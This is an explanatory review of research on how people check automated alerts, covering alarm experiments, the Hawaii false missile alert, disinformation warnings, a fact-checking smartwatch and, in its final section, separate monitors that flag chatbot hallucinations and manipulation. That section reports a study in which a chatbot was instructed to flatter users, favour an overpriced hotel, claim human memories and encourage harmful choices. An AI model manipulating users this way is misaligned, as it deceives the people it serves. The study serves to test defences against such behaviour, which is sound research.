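The extra task changed behaviour much more than the longer check did, which is odd because both increased the points students gave up by checking by a similar proportion. The longer check took 1.75 times as much time. The coolant task didn't change the length of a check, but students now earned about 163 points per 100 containers from their other work instead of about 92, or nearly 1.8 times as much. Someone weighing up points should have reacted to both changes in much the same way. (The comparison is rough, because part of a coolant change is waiting for tanks to empty and fill.) The students may have responded more to the number of jobs they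 had to attend to than to the seconds each check took. But with only 12 students at each PPV, the experiment with longer checks could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which workload affected how people responded. Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that a heavier workload considerably strengthened the cry-wolf effect, while in other studies busier people followed moderately reliable decision aids more often. These results are compatible if busy people stop checking and respond quickly based on the detector's record, ignoring alerts that are usually false and obeying those that are usually true.

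### When a check is worth its cost

Wiczorek and Meyer deducted a fixed number of points for each check, which makes the value of checking easy to calculate. The 72 students saw a blurred picture of nine digits for one second, together with a cue indicating whether it contained a 3. They could decide immediately or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. A correct decision earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

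Suppose that a cue is correct with probability v and that the student's decision after a second look is correct with probability a. Leaving aside anything the student noticed in the first second, the average earnings are

accepting the cue: 10v − 10(1 − v) = 20v − 10

checking it first: 10a − 10(1 − a) − 2 = 20a − 12

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a exceeds v by more than 0.1. With a PPV of 0.6, checking an alert is worthwhile if it makes the student more than 70% accurate. With a PPV of 0.8, it has to make the student more than 90% accurate. If a cue is correct more than 90% of the time, checking is never worthwhile, because even perfect accuracy would gain less than the two points lost by checking.

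Checking everything is therefore very useful with a poor detector and wasteful with an excellent one. The table is based on the assumption that a second look always reveals the truth.

| Share of cues that are correct | Points per 100 cues, accepting all | Points per 100 cues, checking all | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 80% | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| 90% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
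| 99% | 980 | 800 | −180 |

These gains shrink quickly when the check is less reliable. If students were right only 85% of the time after a second look, checking every cue would earn 500 points per 100 cues. That is more than they would earn by accepting every cue when 60% are correct, but less than they would earn by doing so when 80% are correct.

Real errors seldom cost the same in both directions. Let M again be the cost of ignoring a true alert and F the cost of a needless response, and let C be the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Without a check, ignoring an alert costs PPV × M on average and acting on it costs (1 − PPV) × F. A check is worthwhile when C is smaller than both, which happens when

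C/M < PPV < 1 − C/F

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the wrong response to an alert scored 20 points less than the right one (losing 10 instead of gaining 10), and each check deducted 2 points. Checking could therefore be worthwhile for PPVs between 0.1 and 0.9, and a smaller deduction would have widened that range at both ends. If ignoring a true alert had scored 2,000 points less than acting on it, checking would have been worthwhile even when only one alert in 500 was true. Checking nearly every alert can therefore be sensible when a miss would be disastrous and a check takes a few seconds.

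The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what Manzey and colleagues' students wasted on alarms that were nearly always false. The 14 or so arithmetic problems they gave up were worth about 21 points per 100 containers. At a PPV of 0.1, about 4 of the 42 or so alarms per 100 containers were true, and catching those four instead of ignoring them was worth 16 points. At a PPV of 0.3, about 14 alarms were true, and catching them was worth over 50 points. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", but on these figures it lost students a few points at 0.1 and gained them many more at 0.3. The estimate compares different groups of students and averages the lost work over three PPVs, so it shows only that the waste was probably small.

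### Whether the students checked the cues that most needed it

Wiczorek and Meyer compared three detectors. One was equally good in both directions, with a PPV and an NPV of 0.8. Another was prone to false alarms, with a PPV of 0.6 and an NPV of 0.8, and the remaining one was prone to misses, with these values reversed. A perfect check was worth 6 points on a cue that was correct 60% of the time and only 2 points on one that was correct 80% of the time. Students who followed these values would have concentrated on the alerts of the detector prone to false alarms and on the silences of the one prone to misses. (The "silence" here was a visible cue reporting that the digit was absent.)

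The students showed no clear sign of doing so. The type of detector did not significantly affect how often they re-checked or how they divided their checks between alerts and silences. The clearest result by far was that they preferred to re-check silences. This seems like a sensible response to the miss-prone detector's low NPV, but they showed the same preference with the evenly balanced detector. Their habits also stayed the same across two blocks of 80 pictures, so they did not become more selective with practice.

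Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the preference for re-checking silences to a fear of missing something. The search task may explain it more simply. Students who spotted a 3 had their answer, but those who saw none might have overlooked it. With the evenly balanced detector, a 3 was present in 80% of the pictures that came with an alert but in only 20% of those that came with a silence. After a silence, students would therefore have been more likely to finish the first second without finding a 3, and so would have had more reason to look again.

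According to the paper's abstract, the higher-stakes cancer story increased re-checking with all three detectors, but in the detailed results the increase came from the detector prone to false alarms. That difference between detectors was barely statistically significant, with about 12 students in each combination of detector and story. It is reasonable to conclude that perceived stakes can increase checking, but the experiment is weak evidence that they do so only when false alarms are common. Wiczorek and Meyer did not report how accurate students were after a second look, so it is also unclear whether the extra checks in the cancer version were worthwhile.

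### Why people check alerts that are almost certainly false

Manzey and colleagues suggest two reasons why students kept checking at a PPV of 0.1. Because they were playing chemical plant operators, the students may have felt that a miss was worse than a false alarm, even though both counted equally in the scoring. In the notation above, they would have been acting as if M were much larger than the experimenters had set it. Alternatively, people may find it more uncomfortable to be wrong after contradicting a machine than after following it. They would then want evidence before dismissing a cue but not before obeying one, even if nothing dangerous could happen.

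Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the danger. Participants did a low-risk monitoring task with a aid described as an "assistant system". Its cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other, so both groups faced the same 10% uncertainty. People whose cues were usually wrong put a great deal of effort into checking them, while those whose cues were usually right did not, almost exactly as in the chemical plant. Because the effect did not depend on an alarm or a hazardous setting, this result favours the explanation that people are uncomfortable contradicting a machine.

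In the chemical plant, the group with the highest base rate of faults had an NPV of only 0.41, so about six in ten green lights were wrong. Reworking every container that got a green light would have been right more often than letting it pass. Yet when students could check, they almost never reworked one without checking first. This also hints that they cared about more than avoiding misses, because otherwise some of them should have reworked containers without checking, particularly when they were busy.

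Reluctance to contradict the system would, by itself, lead people to accept alerts and silences equally readily when both are equally accurate, but the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study re-checked silences more. Unless the search task caused that difference, people probably both dislike dismissing an alert without evidence and worry about what a silent detector may have missed.

### Checking a trusted system too little

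People can also check too little, particularly when a system has usually been right. Automation researchers call this complacency. They measure it by comparing the readings a person looked at before accepting the system's advice with the readings needed to verify that advice.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 23 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave an alert, named the cause and recommended a repair. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters had warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Its first 11 diagnoses in the test were correct, and the 12th was wrong.

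During the first nine faults, students looked at an average of 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When they then received a wrong diagnosis, 74% ordered the repair it called for. Students who caught the error had been looking at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Checking too few readings probably caused many of the errors, but the comparison doesn't prove this, since students who understood the system better may have been both more thorough and better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

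Half the students had also experienced two misses in training, meaning faults during which the aid stayed silent. In the test, these students looked at about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for students who had only received the verbal warning. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others. By the next miss, the gap had almost disappeared, because the others had now seen the aid fail too.

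However, the experienced group verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than anyone else. By contrast, students in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) who saw wrong diagnoses in training verified later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People apparently learn about the accuracy of the particular function they have seen fail. This fits the distinction between compliance and reliance better than it fits the finding that false alarms undermine trust in a whole device.

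In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how long such a lesson lasts. They gave 88 students a similar aid, which made a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these, 4.5% accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the necessary readings and the others at 92%, and the difference persisted throughout. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase the number of students who accepted the wrong one, but with only 11 such errors in total, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

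Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they looked at, and the fifth apparently noticed the contradiction but accepted the diagnosis anyway. Bahner and colleagues found the same problem in 20% of the students who ordered the wrong repair. In terms of the earlier calculation, these students did all the work of a check without improving their accuracy. A log of mouse clicks will therefore overestimate how well people verify a system.

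The measure may also overstate how often people check too little, because it treats complete verification as the ideal however much time or effort it takes. After 11 correct diagnoses, a student could reasonably expect the next one to be correct. In Reichenbach and colleagues' simulation, a wrong repair only left the alarm on and the student in manual control until a correct repair was complete. A quick partial check might have been the best use of time in those conditions. The same habit would be dangerous in a real spacecraft, where a single wrong repair could do lasting harm.

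The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not disappear with simple practice. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following a faulty decision aid. In the spacecraft experiments, however, encountering a wrong diagnosis early made this error much rarer but did not eliminate it.

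### When checking follows accuracy

People adjust to a detector's accuracy more readily when checking silences than when checking alerts. In the chemical plant with eight-second checks, students checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98 but about 40% of them at 0.93, and they checked more as the NPV fell further. They responded less when they also had the coolant task, checking only about 9% at 0.93 and 30% at 0.72. Students adjusted their checking of alerts only at higher PPVs, checking fewer as the PPV rose towards 0.9. At low PPVs, they became selective only when the coolant task made them busy.

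Adjusting to a poor detector takes effort even when the adjustment succeeds. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared people working unaided with people using alarms that were prone to misses, at four levels of reliability from about 69% to 94%. All the alarm systems improved monitoring, but with the least reliable one, people had to spread their attention in a more demanding way and did worse on another task.

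People who know a detector's error rates may still not take them fully into account. Manzey and colleagues told their students exactly how often the alarms were true, and those at a PPV of 0.1 still checked nearly all of them. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found a similar insensitivity in how much people would pay for a warning signal. Participants offered less for worse signals, but the drop was smaller than theory predicted. When the event was unlikely, they did not fully allow for the cost of extra false alarms, and neither their attitude to risk nor their skill with probabilities could fully explain this. Buying a signal is a different decision from checking one, but in both cases people responded too weakly to false alarms about rare events.

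People may also check less when a colleague is present, because each can leave the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner, and concluded that two people notice no more than one if both neglect to check.

People are therefore most likely to match their checking to a detector's accuracy when they have personally seen the relevant kind of error and are busy enough that a needless check takes time from other work, but not so busy that they stop checking. They are least likely to do so when alerts are nearly always false but easy to check, or when the system has not yet visibly failed. Laboratory checks also tend to be unusually conclusive. The heat image in the chemical plant always showed whether the alert was right, whereas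 a nurse who finds a patient looking well may still not know whether the monitor has detected something real.

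## What the public does after a warning

Unlike control room operators, people who receive a public warning rarely have instruments to check it against. They can't see a missile on its way or measure a river upstream, so they turn on the television, search online or ask whoever is nearby. Disaster researchers call this milling, which means seeking, sharing and confirming information before acting on a warning. Milling can expose a false alert, but it also delays people who may have only minutes to protect themselves.

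### Why a warning starts a search

According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), people almost always take some time to act after receiving an alert, partly because of milling and partly because they first want to find those closest to them.

START, an American research consortium on terrorism and disasters, describes a sequence in which people have to understand a warning, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do before they act. Somebody who gets a flood alert at midnight may wonder whether it covers their street, whether the water is really rising and whether the neighbours are leaving. Milling can settle any of these questions. *Milling and Public Warnings* draws on emergent norm theory to explain why people turn to each other. According to the theory, emergencies fall outside ordinary routines, so people have no ready-made rule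 to follow and work one out by watching and talking to others.

Milling, the search for more information before acting on a warning, does not necessarily indicate distrust, unlike the cry-wolf effect. A person who fully believes a flood alert may still look up the nearest high ground.

If people search because the message leaves something out, a fuller message should shorten the search. The United States sends Wireless Emergency Alerts to all compatible phones in a threatened area. These messages were at first limited to 90 characters and could not include web links. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported START's conclusion that this was too short to convince people to protect themselves. The limit later rose to 360 characters. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, checked whether messages named their source, the hazard, the location,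 the timing and what to do. Only 8.5% included all five, and the source and timing were most often missing. Longer messages were more likely to be complete, and Olson and colleagues say complete messages can reduce delay.

START also surveyed people after a real emergency, the September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. Its interviewers telephoned 496 residents who had received a mobile alert and 597 people from the general population. Government Technology reports that almost 50% of people checked the media within 15 minutes of receiving an alert, whereas only 30% had been following the flood in the media beforehand. The alerts probably prompted some of this checking, but the two figures don't show how much. The flood was getting worse, so some people would have checked the news anyway, and much of the 50% may be people who were already following it.

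### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent out an alert that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. The message told people to seek shelter immediately and said that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

Twitter preserves some of people's immediate reactions. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,880 original tweets posted before the correction. One of the four themes they identified was "authentication", meaning attempts to find out whether the alert was real. For example, one person asked where the news about the missile was. They did not report how common each theme was, and they selected tweets by keyword, so some may have come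 from people far from Hawaii. Snopes (2018), the fact-checking site, reported that so many people looked for information that they crashed a Department of Defense website for Hawaii.

Many people were also searching for instructions. The alert was less than 90 characters long and named neither its sender nor the time the missile would arrive. The NZ Herald reported a spike in searches on how to survive a nuclear attack. Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher who flew to Hawaii two days later to interview people, found more confusion than panic. The University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons* reports that people told her they hadn't known where to shelter or whether to collect their children from school. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers find less panic than expected after Hawaii missile alert*, she also said more people than she expected had looked elsewhere to confirm the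 alert.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether most people searched for information or took shelter. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that Sarah DeYoung and colleagues surveyed island residents and found that most looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed interviews that 207 people had given to the media. They counted 136 who took protective action and estimated that 64 may not have tried to confirm the alert.

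Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as protective action. Gissing and Avci's category includes 23 people who called or texted others to alert them and 22 who did so to express their emotions. Disaster researchers would count at least the first group as milling. Only 70 of the actions were attempts to get out of the open, shelter in a building, or leave a building to shelter elsewhere. Another difference is that the survey asked about immediate shelter, so someone who searched for information for five minutes and then hid in the bathroom would fit both findings. Neither study gives a dependable percentage for the whole population, particularly because journalists tend to interview people with dramatic stories.

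People who searched for information after the Hawaii missile alert could learn that it was false about 25 minutes before the correction reached phones. Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, tweeted at 8:19 that it was a false alarm, and the emergency agency did the same a minute later. In Gissing and Avci's interviews, 21 people said they had discovered the error through social media and 12 through the official text.

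The same search could have been fatal in a real attack. Gissing and Avci put the expected time to impact at 12 to 15 minutes, so someone who stayed in the open until 8:19 looking for confirmation would have had almost no time left to take cover. People don't always have to choose between checking and acting, though. They can go to an inner room first and search from there, and if the alert is false, they are inconvenienced for a few minutes. The operators in the chemical plant experiments couldn't act first and check later, because they had to decide whether to check a container before they reworked it.

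The error also affected trust, though apparently not in every kind of warning. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. She added that false alarms generally don't lead people to disregard later warnings, but the tornado studies disagree with one another on this.

### Warnings about disinformation in search results

Experiments on web warnings can record what people open, whereas researchers studying a public emergency afterward have to rely on what people remember or post. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) tested whether warnings modelled on those that browsers use against malicious websites would send people to another source of information.

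In a laboratory study, 40 students looked up simple facts on Google, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. For each fact, the researchers named two websites and asked the student to start with one of them, but let the student switch to the other for any reason. In two of the four searches, the first site carried a disinformation warning. Half the students saw an in-page warning, a line of text and a red icon beside the search result. The other half saw a full-page warning that blocked the site, so they had to go back or click through two more steps to reach it.

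| | In-page warning | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|
| Times students met the warning | 40 | 40 |
| Turned away and used another source | 7 | 22 |
| Opened the flagged page, then another source | 4 | 1 |
| Opened only the flagged page | 29 | 17 |
| Total visits to another source | 11 | 23 |

Students went to another source about twice as often after full-page warnings as after in-page ones, largely because they overlooked or misunderstood the in-page warnings. Thirteen of the 20 students who received in-page warnings did not know they had seen a disinformation warning. Four had noticed nothing, and nine had seen the icon but not the text. Everybody noticed the full-page warning, but only 12 of 20 understood what it was about. Seven others mistook it for a virus or some other threat and went back without reading it.

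Kaiser and colleagues then repeated the full-page test online with 238 paid workers and eight warning designs. Some designs explained calmly that the site contained false or misleading information, while others used a red background and threatening language. Participants visited another source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one.

The content of the warning made no measurable difference. Liberal participants went elsewhere 87% of the time after seeing the design they rated most informative and 85% of the time after the least informative, which said only that the website was dangerous and did not mention disinformation. Among conservatives, the rate was slightly lower for the most informative design than for the least informative (76% compared with 83%), but these figures come from only 25 and 46 encounters. Designs that people found more frightening were no more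 effective. Groups this small could have missed a moderate effect, but the message clearly wasn't responsible for most of the change.

Kaiser and colleagues suggest that friction, meaning the inconvenience of the interruption, may explain much of the warning's effect. They had some evidence from the laboratory, where some students preferred to pick another result rather than read the warning and decide whether to believe it. They did not test the idea in the online study, and its design gives some reason to doubt it. Both buttons were visible from the start, so participants could reach the flagged page with one click. Most instead went back, which also took one click but then required them to choose and open another result.

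A more likely explanation is that people take any full-page warning as a sign that something is wrong, whatever it says, because browsers have used such pages to warn of malware for years. Participants also earned a bonus for correct answers and had other results to choose from, so they lost little by avoiding a suspect page. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing some people a neutral full-page message and varying the number of clicks needed to continue.

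The warnings seldom led people to compare sources. Of the 23 visits to another source after a full-page warning in the laboratory, 22 came from students who went there instead of opening the flagged page. Only one student read the flagged page and then visited another source, compared with four after an in-page warning. The online results fit the same pattern, since participants turned back from 84% of warnings and visited another source in 86% of cases.

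The warnings in these experiments were in effect false alarms, because the flagged pages online were real news stories that contained the correct answer. Participants who avoided them usually lost nothing, since other pages had the answer too, but someone looking for a story that only one outlet had covered would have missed it. Seven of the students said they distrusted browser warnings because they had seen false ones before, or because their school's network had blocked too many harmless sites.

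### A fact-checker on the wrist

A search engine can interrupt someone before they open a page, but people hear many false claims in conversations and videos, where stopping to check is awkward. In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) tested a smartwatch that vibrates when it detects a false claim and shows a sentence explaining why the claim is false. The researchers simulated the detector by choosing the claims in advance and programming the watch to vibrate at the right moments, with a few deliberate mistakes.

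Thirty-four university staff and students each saw two sets of eight short clips, one set with the watch and one without. The clips contained true and false claims on everyday subjects, such as whether wearing socks in bed improves circulation. Participants could pause, rewind or search the web whenever they liked. The watch was right about seven out of eight claims, but participants did not know its accuracy.

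The watch made people better at recognising false claims. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), their average belief in false claims fell from 3.61 before the clips to 2.38 afterwards. Without the watch, their average belief in false claims ended at 3.92. Average belief in true claims ended at about the same level with and without the watch.

Participants also carried out an average of 10.47 "verification activities" with the watch and 5.26 without it. The count included pauses, rewinds, web searches and glances at the watch, which were possible only in the condition with the watch. The watch vibrated about three to five times per set, depending on which mistakes it made, so a single glance at each alert would account for most or all of the 5.21 extra activities. Gupta and colleagues counted glances because participants knew they could find out more from the explanation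 the watch would display.

Total time did not rise either. Participants spent about eight minutes on each set with or without the watch, including nearly five minutes of video. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people glanced at the watch in addition to their other checking, and that this took little extra time. The unchanged total would also be consistent with glances replacing some searches. Either way, the unchanged total is hard to reconcile with a large increase in web searches.

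The deliberate mistakes show how useful the extra activity was. The table gives the approximate change in belief between the first questionnaire and the one after the clips, in points on the seven-point scale.

| | Watch vibrated | Watch stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | −1.5 (correct alert) | slightly above 0 (miss) |
| True claim | −1 (false alarm) | +1.5 (correct silence) |

When the watch wrongly flagged true claims, people became more sceptical of them, almost as much as they did of correctly flagged false claims. When the watch did not flag true claims, belief in them rose by about 1.5 points, so a false alarm made a difference of about 2.5 points. The extra activity did not protect people from the detector's errors. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 31 responses to false alarms, and these covered very few claims, since each set had only one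 or two mistakes.

In the version with a false alarm, four out of five alerts were correct, so someone who knew nothing about the subject would usually have been right to believe them. But participants could not tell which alert was wrong without looking beyond the watch. A few were inclined to do so, including one who said that if the watch contradicted something he strongly believed, he would be annoyed enough to look elsewhere and prove it wrong. Others said that they had waited for the watch to vibrate before judging a claim, and one felt afterwards that he had been "too trusting".

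Misses did less harm than false alarms. When the watch failed to flag a false claim, people's belief in the claim hardly changed, which suggests that they did not take the lack of an alert as confirmation. One participant with a background in physics began to doubt the watch after noticing that it hadn't flagged a claim about a car powered by radio waves. These results are even less certain than those for false alarms because they come from just 14 responses.

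### When warnings on social media make mistakes

The watch helped people on average despite its errors, but Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) found in *From TikTok to Telegram* that more errors can eliminate the benefit. They had 1,004 Americans each rate 18 simulated posts from TikTok, Telegram or X. Half the posts contained misinformation. Depending on the group, the false posts came with a professional fact-check, a note from other users, a list of clues that the post was unreliable (called indicators) or a prompt to think about its accuracy. Another group watched a video about manipulation techniques beforehand, and control groups received no help.

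When the warnings were always correct, participants rated false posts with fact-checks or indicators as significantly less accurate than the control groups did. Notes from other users had a weaker effect. None of the measures significantly reduced participants' willingness to share the false posts. The platform made little difference.

Other groups saw versions that failed to flag three of the nine false posts and wrongly flagged two of the nine true ones. None of these flawed interventions significantly changed how accurate people thought the misinformation was. In an interview for ATHENE's *New study* (2026), Hartwig said the positive effect had disappeared completely.

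Part of this loss would occur even if people fully believed every warning they saw. Three of the nine false posts had no warning, so the average effect across all nine would be only two-thirds of the original. These missed posts could also carry a generic message suggesting that they were probably accurate, which would reduce the average further. A smaller effect is also harder to detect, so it may not be zero even if it is no longer statistically significant. But if the effect did vanish, people must also have given less weight to the correct warnings or followed the incorrect reassurances.

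The two 2026 experiments are easier to reconcile once their error rates are side by side.

| | Watch with a false alarm | Watch with a miss | Error-prone social media warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 13 of 18 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| NPV | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The social media warnings were wrong 28% of the time, with both kinds of error, compared with 12.5% for the watch. Participants therefore had many more chances to notice mistakes. They could also read comments and look at the profile of whoever had posted, while the watch users heard a claim once in a passing video. Unlike Hartwig and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues also avoided political topics.

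Hartwig concluded in the interview that such labels build trust only when users think they are entirely accurate. Her experiment does not establish this, because it compared only flawless warnings with ones that were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Gupta and colleagues' watch had an error rate between those two, and it worked. Hartwig and colleagues note that they set the error rate higher than that of recent detectors so that people would notice mistakes within 18 posts, and that professional fact-checkers probably make far fewer mistakes.

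Larger studies confirm that incorrect warnings can reduce belief in true information. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 170,000 observations in Germany, Italy and Britain on corrections that social media users post under news stories. Corrections reduced belief in false stories, but mistaken corrections could also reduce belief in true ones. Even correct warnings may have this side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures corrected false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

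### Explanations and independent evidence

Reading the explanation on a watch and checking another news site are both ways of looking for more information, but they protect people from different problems. The explanation comes from the same system as the alert. It can help someone understand the alert, and a reader who knows the subject may notice poor reasoning. Other readers cannot use it to tell whether the alert is correct, because wrong alerts come with explanations too. Another news site provides independent evidence only if it would not make the same mistake for the same reason.

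Suppose that four out of five alerts from a fact-checker are correct, so a claim that triggers an alert has an 80% chance of being false. Reading an explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the alert is right or wrong leaves that chance at 80%. Now suppose that the person consults another source, which judges nine out of ten claims correctly and makes its errors independently of the fact-checker. The odds that the claim is false start at 4 to 1. If the source agrees with the alert, the odds increase by a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), which raises the chance to about 97%, and if it disagrees, they shrink by the same factor, which lowers the chance to about 31%.

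| What the person does after the alert | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 80% |
| Reads an explanation that sounds equally convincing either way | 80% |
| Finds that an independent source agrees | 97% |
| Finds that an independent source disagrees | 31% |

Only the last of these would lead a sensible person to reject the alert. By this standard, most of the students who saw a full-page warning in Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory did not check it. They read an independent source about the fact they were looking for, but they never opened the flagged page, so they could not find out whether the warning was justified.

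In a public emergency, it can be hard to tell whether a second source is independent. The false missile alert went out on television and radio as well as phones, so people who turned on the television to confirm the text could have seen the same mistake. Eleven of the people in Gissing and Avci's interviews said they had watched television to check, and 15 had contacted other people, many of whom would have received the same text. Sirens were better evidence in principle. Sixteen people listened for them, and four people took no action because they heard none. But Murthy and colleagues quote a tweet that reported sirens going off.

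DeYoung recommends sending official warnings through more channels because people want several cues before they believe one. When the danger is real, this should shorten milling, the time people spend seeking confirmation before they act. But when the alert is false, the same error arriving by phone, television and radio would look like three confirmations, and people would find it harder to discover the truth. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to confirm each alert before it goes out, as Hawaii began doing after its false missile alert.

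People often settle for the explanation because independent evidence takes longer to find. Participants in Gupta and colleagues' study said they didn't verify things mainly because they lacked time, and secondly because they forgot. Several wanted the watch to link to its sources. Links would make it easier to look further, but they would offer an independent check only if they led to evidence that people could judge separately from the watch's verdict.

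## Warnings about an AI assistant's answers

The wearable fact-checker flagged false claims that people heard in videos. A similar monitor can watch a chatbot's replies and alert the user when one looks false, flattering or manipulative. Without an alert, many users would not check the reply. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. A chatbot's errors and nudges are also hard to spot because they come in the same fluent style as its useful help.

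### How a second system watches the first

The monitor is a separate program that receives a copy of each exchange. A classifier, usually another language model, assigns each reply to a category. If the category is problematic, an alert appears beside the chat, but the reply stays unchanged and the user decides what to do. The classifier uses written definitions of behaviours such as flattery to detect manipulation. The monitor can detect hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported, by comparing each sentence with the documents the chatbot was supposed to use.

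A separate monitor need not serve the interests of the company that runs the chatbot. However, it has to read whole conversations, which are often private, so users must share them with another party unless the monitor runs on their own device.

These monitors face the same base-rate problem as other detectors. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several of them on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found only 20 hallucinations. *HalluDetect* (2025) examined replies from a legal chatbot, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined answers to cardiology questions.

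| Material | Detector | Share of alerts that were true (PPV) | Share of real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | Model trained for the task | 7% | 0% |
| Peer reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt | about 83% | 15% |
| Legal chatbot | Two existing detectors | 28–31% | 2–3% |
| Legal chatbot | HalluDetect | 54–55% | 6–19% |
| Cardiology answers | Automatic verifier | 47% | – |

The existing detectors did badly on the legal chatbot partly because they flagged harmless suggestions and common-sense remarks. Most of these detectors would give a user about as many false alerts as true ones, or more.

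### A watchdog beside the chat

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for manipulation with 150 Americans. Participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. In each task, the researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate users in five ways. It flattered them before making a suggestion, praised one product more warmly than its rival, claimed to have human memories or sensations, slipped in a topic they had not raised, and encouraged something harmful, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

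People made a choice after each manipulative message. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use "compliance" to mean choosing the option the chatbot favoured, so people who heeded the monitor's alerts would comply less often.

One group received no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. In the other two groups, an animated dog appeared beside the chat and barked when the classifier detected manipulation. The dog named the suspected kind and asked a question meant to make the user reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

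| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged by users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. It reduced the share of steered suggestions people followed from about 72% to 54%. Because the groups were small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The effect was especially large for the overpriced hotel, which half the people without help chose, compared with 13% of those who received this warning.

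The group that had to reply did not differ significantly from the group without help or the group that could dismiss the warning. The experiment therefore gives no sign that requiring a reply helps, but it does not establish that it does harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may distract people from the suspicious message or lead them to talk themselves into the suggestion. The frequency of the alerts may also have mattered. The monitor flagged nearly 13 of the chatbot's 28 messages, so people in this group had to stop and write after nearly half of them. They might reply more carefully to a few serious alerts.

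Users could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never did, and the median flagging rate was 0% in every group. People who could dismiss the warnings changed their choices but showed no measurable increase in recognizing manipulation. At the end, they rated its presence at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, not significantly different from the 3.5 given by people without help.

The low flagging rate is weak evidence that people noticed nothing, because flagging was voluntary and someone who had just read the dog's warning had little reason to report the same message. The low awareness rating is harder to explain, since the dog had named a suspected manipulation about 13 times. Perhaps the interruption made people hesitate even though they did not believe the dog's diagnosis. Kaiser and colleagues' full-page web warnings may have had a similar effect, since they turned people away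 whatever the text said.

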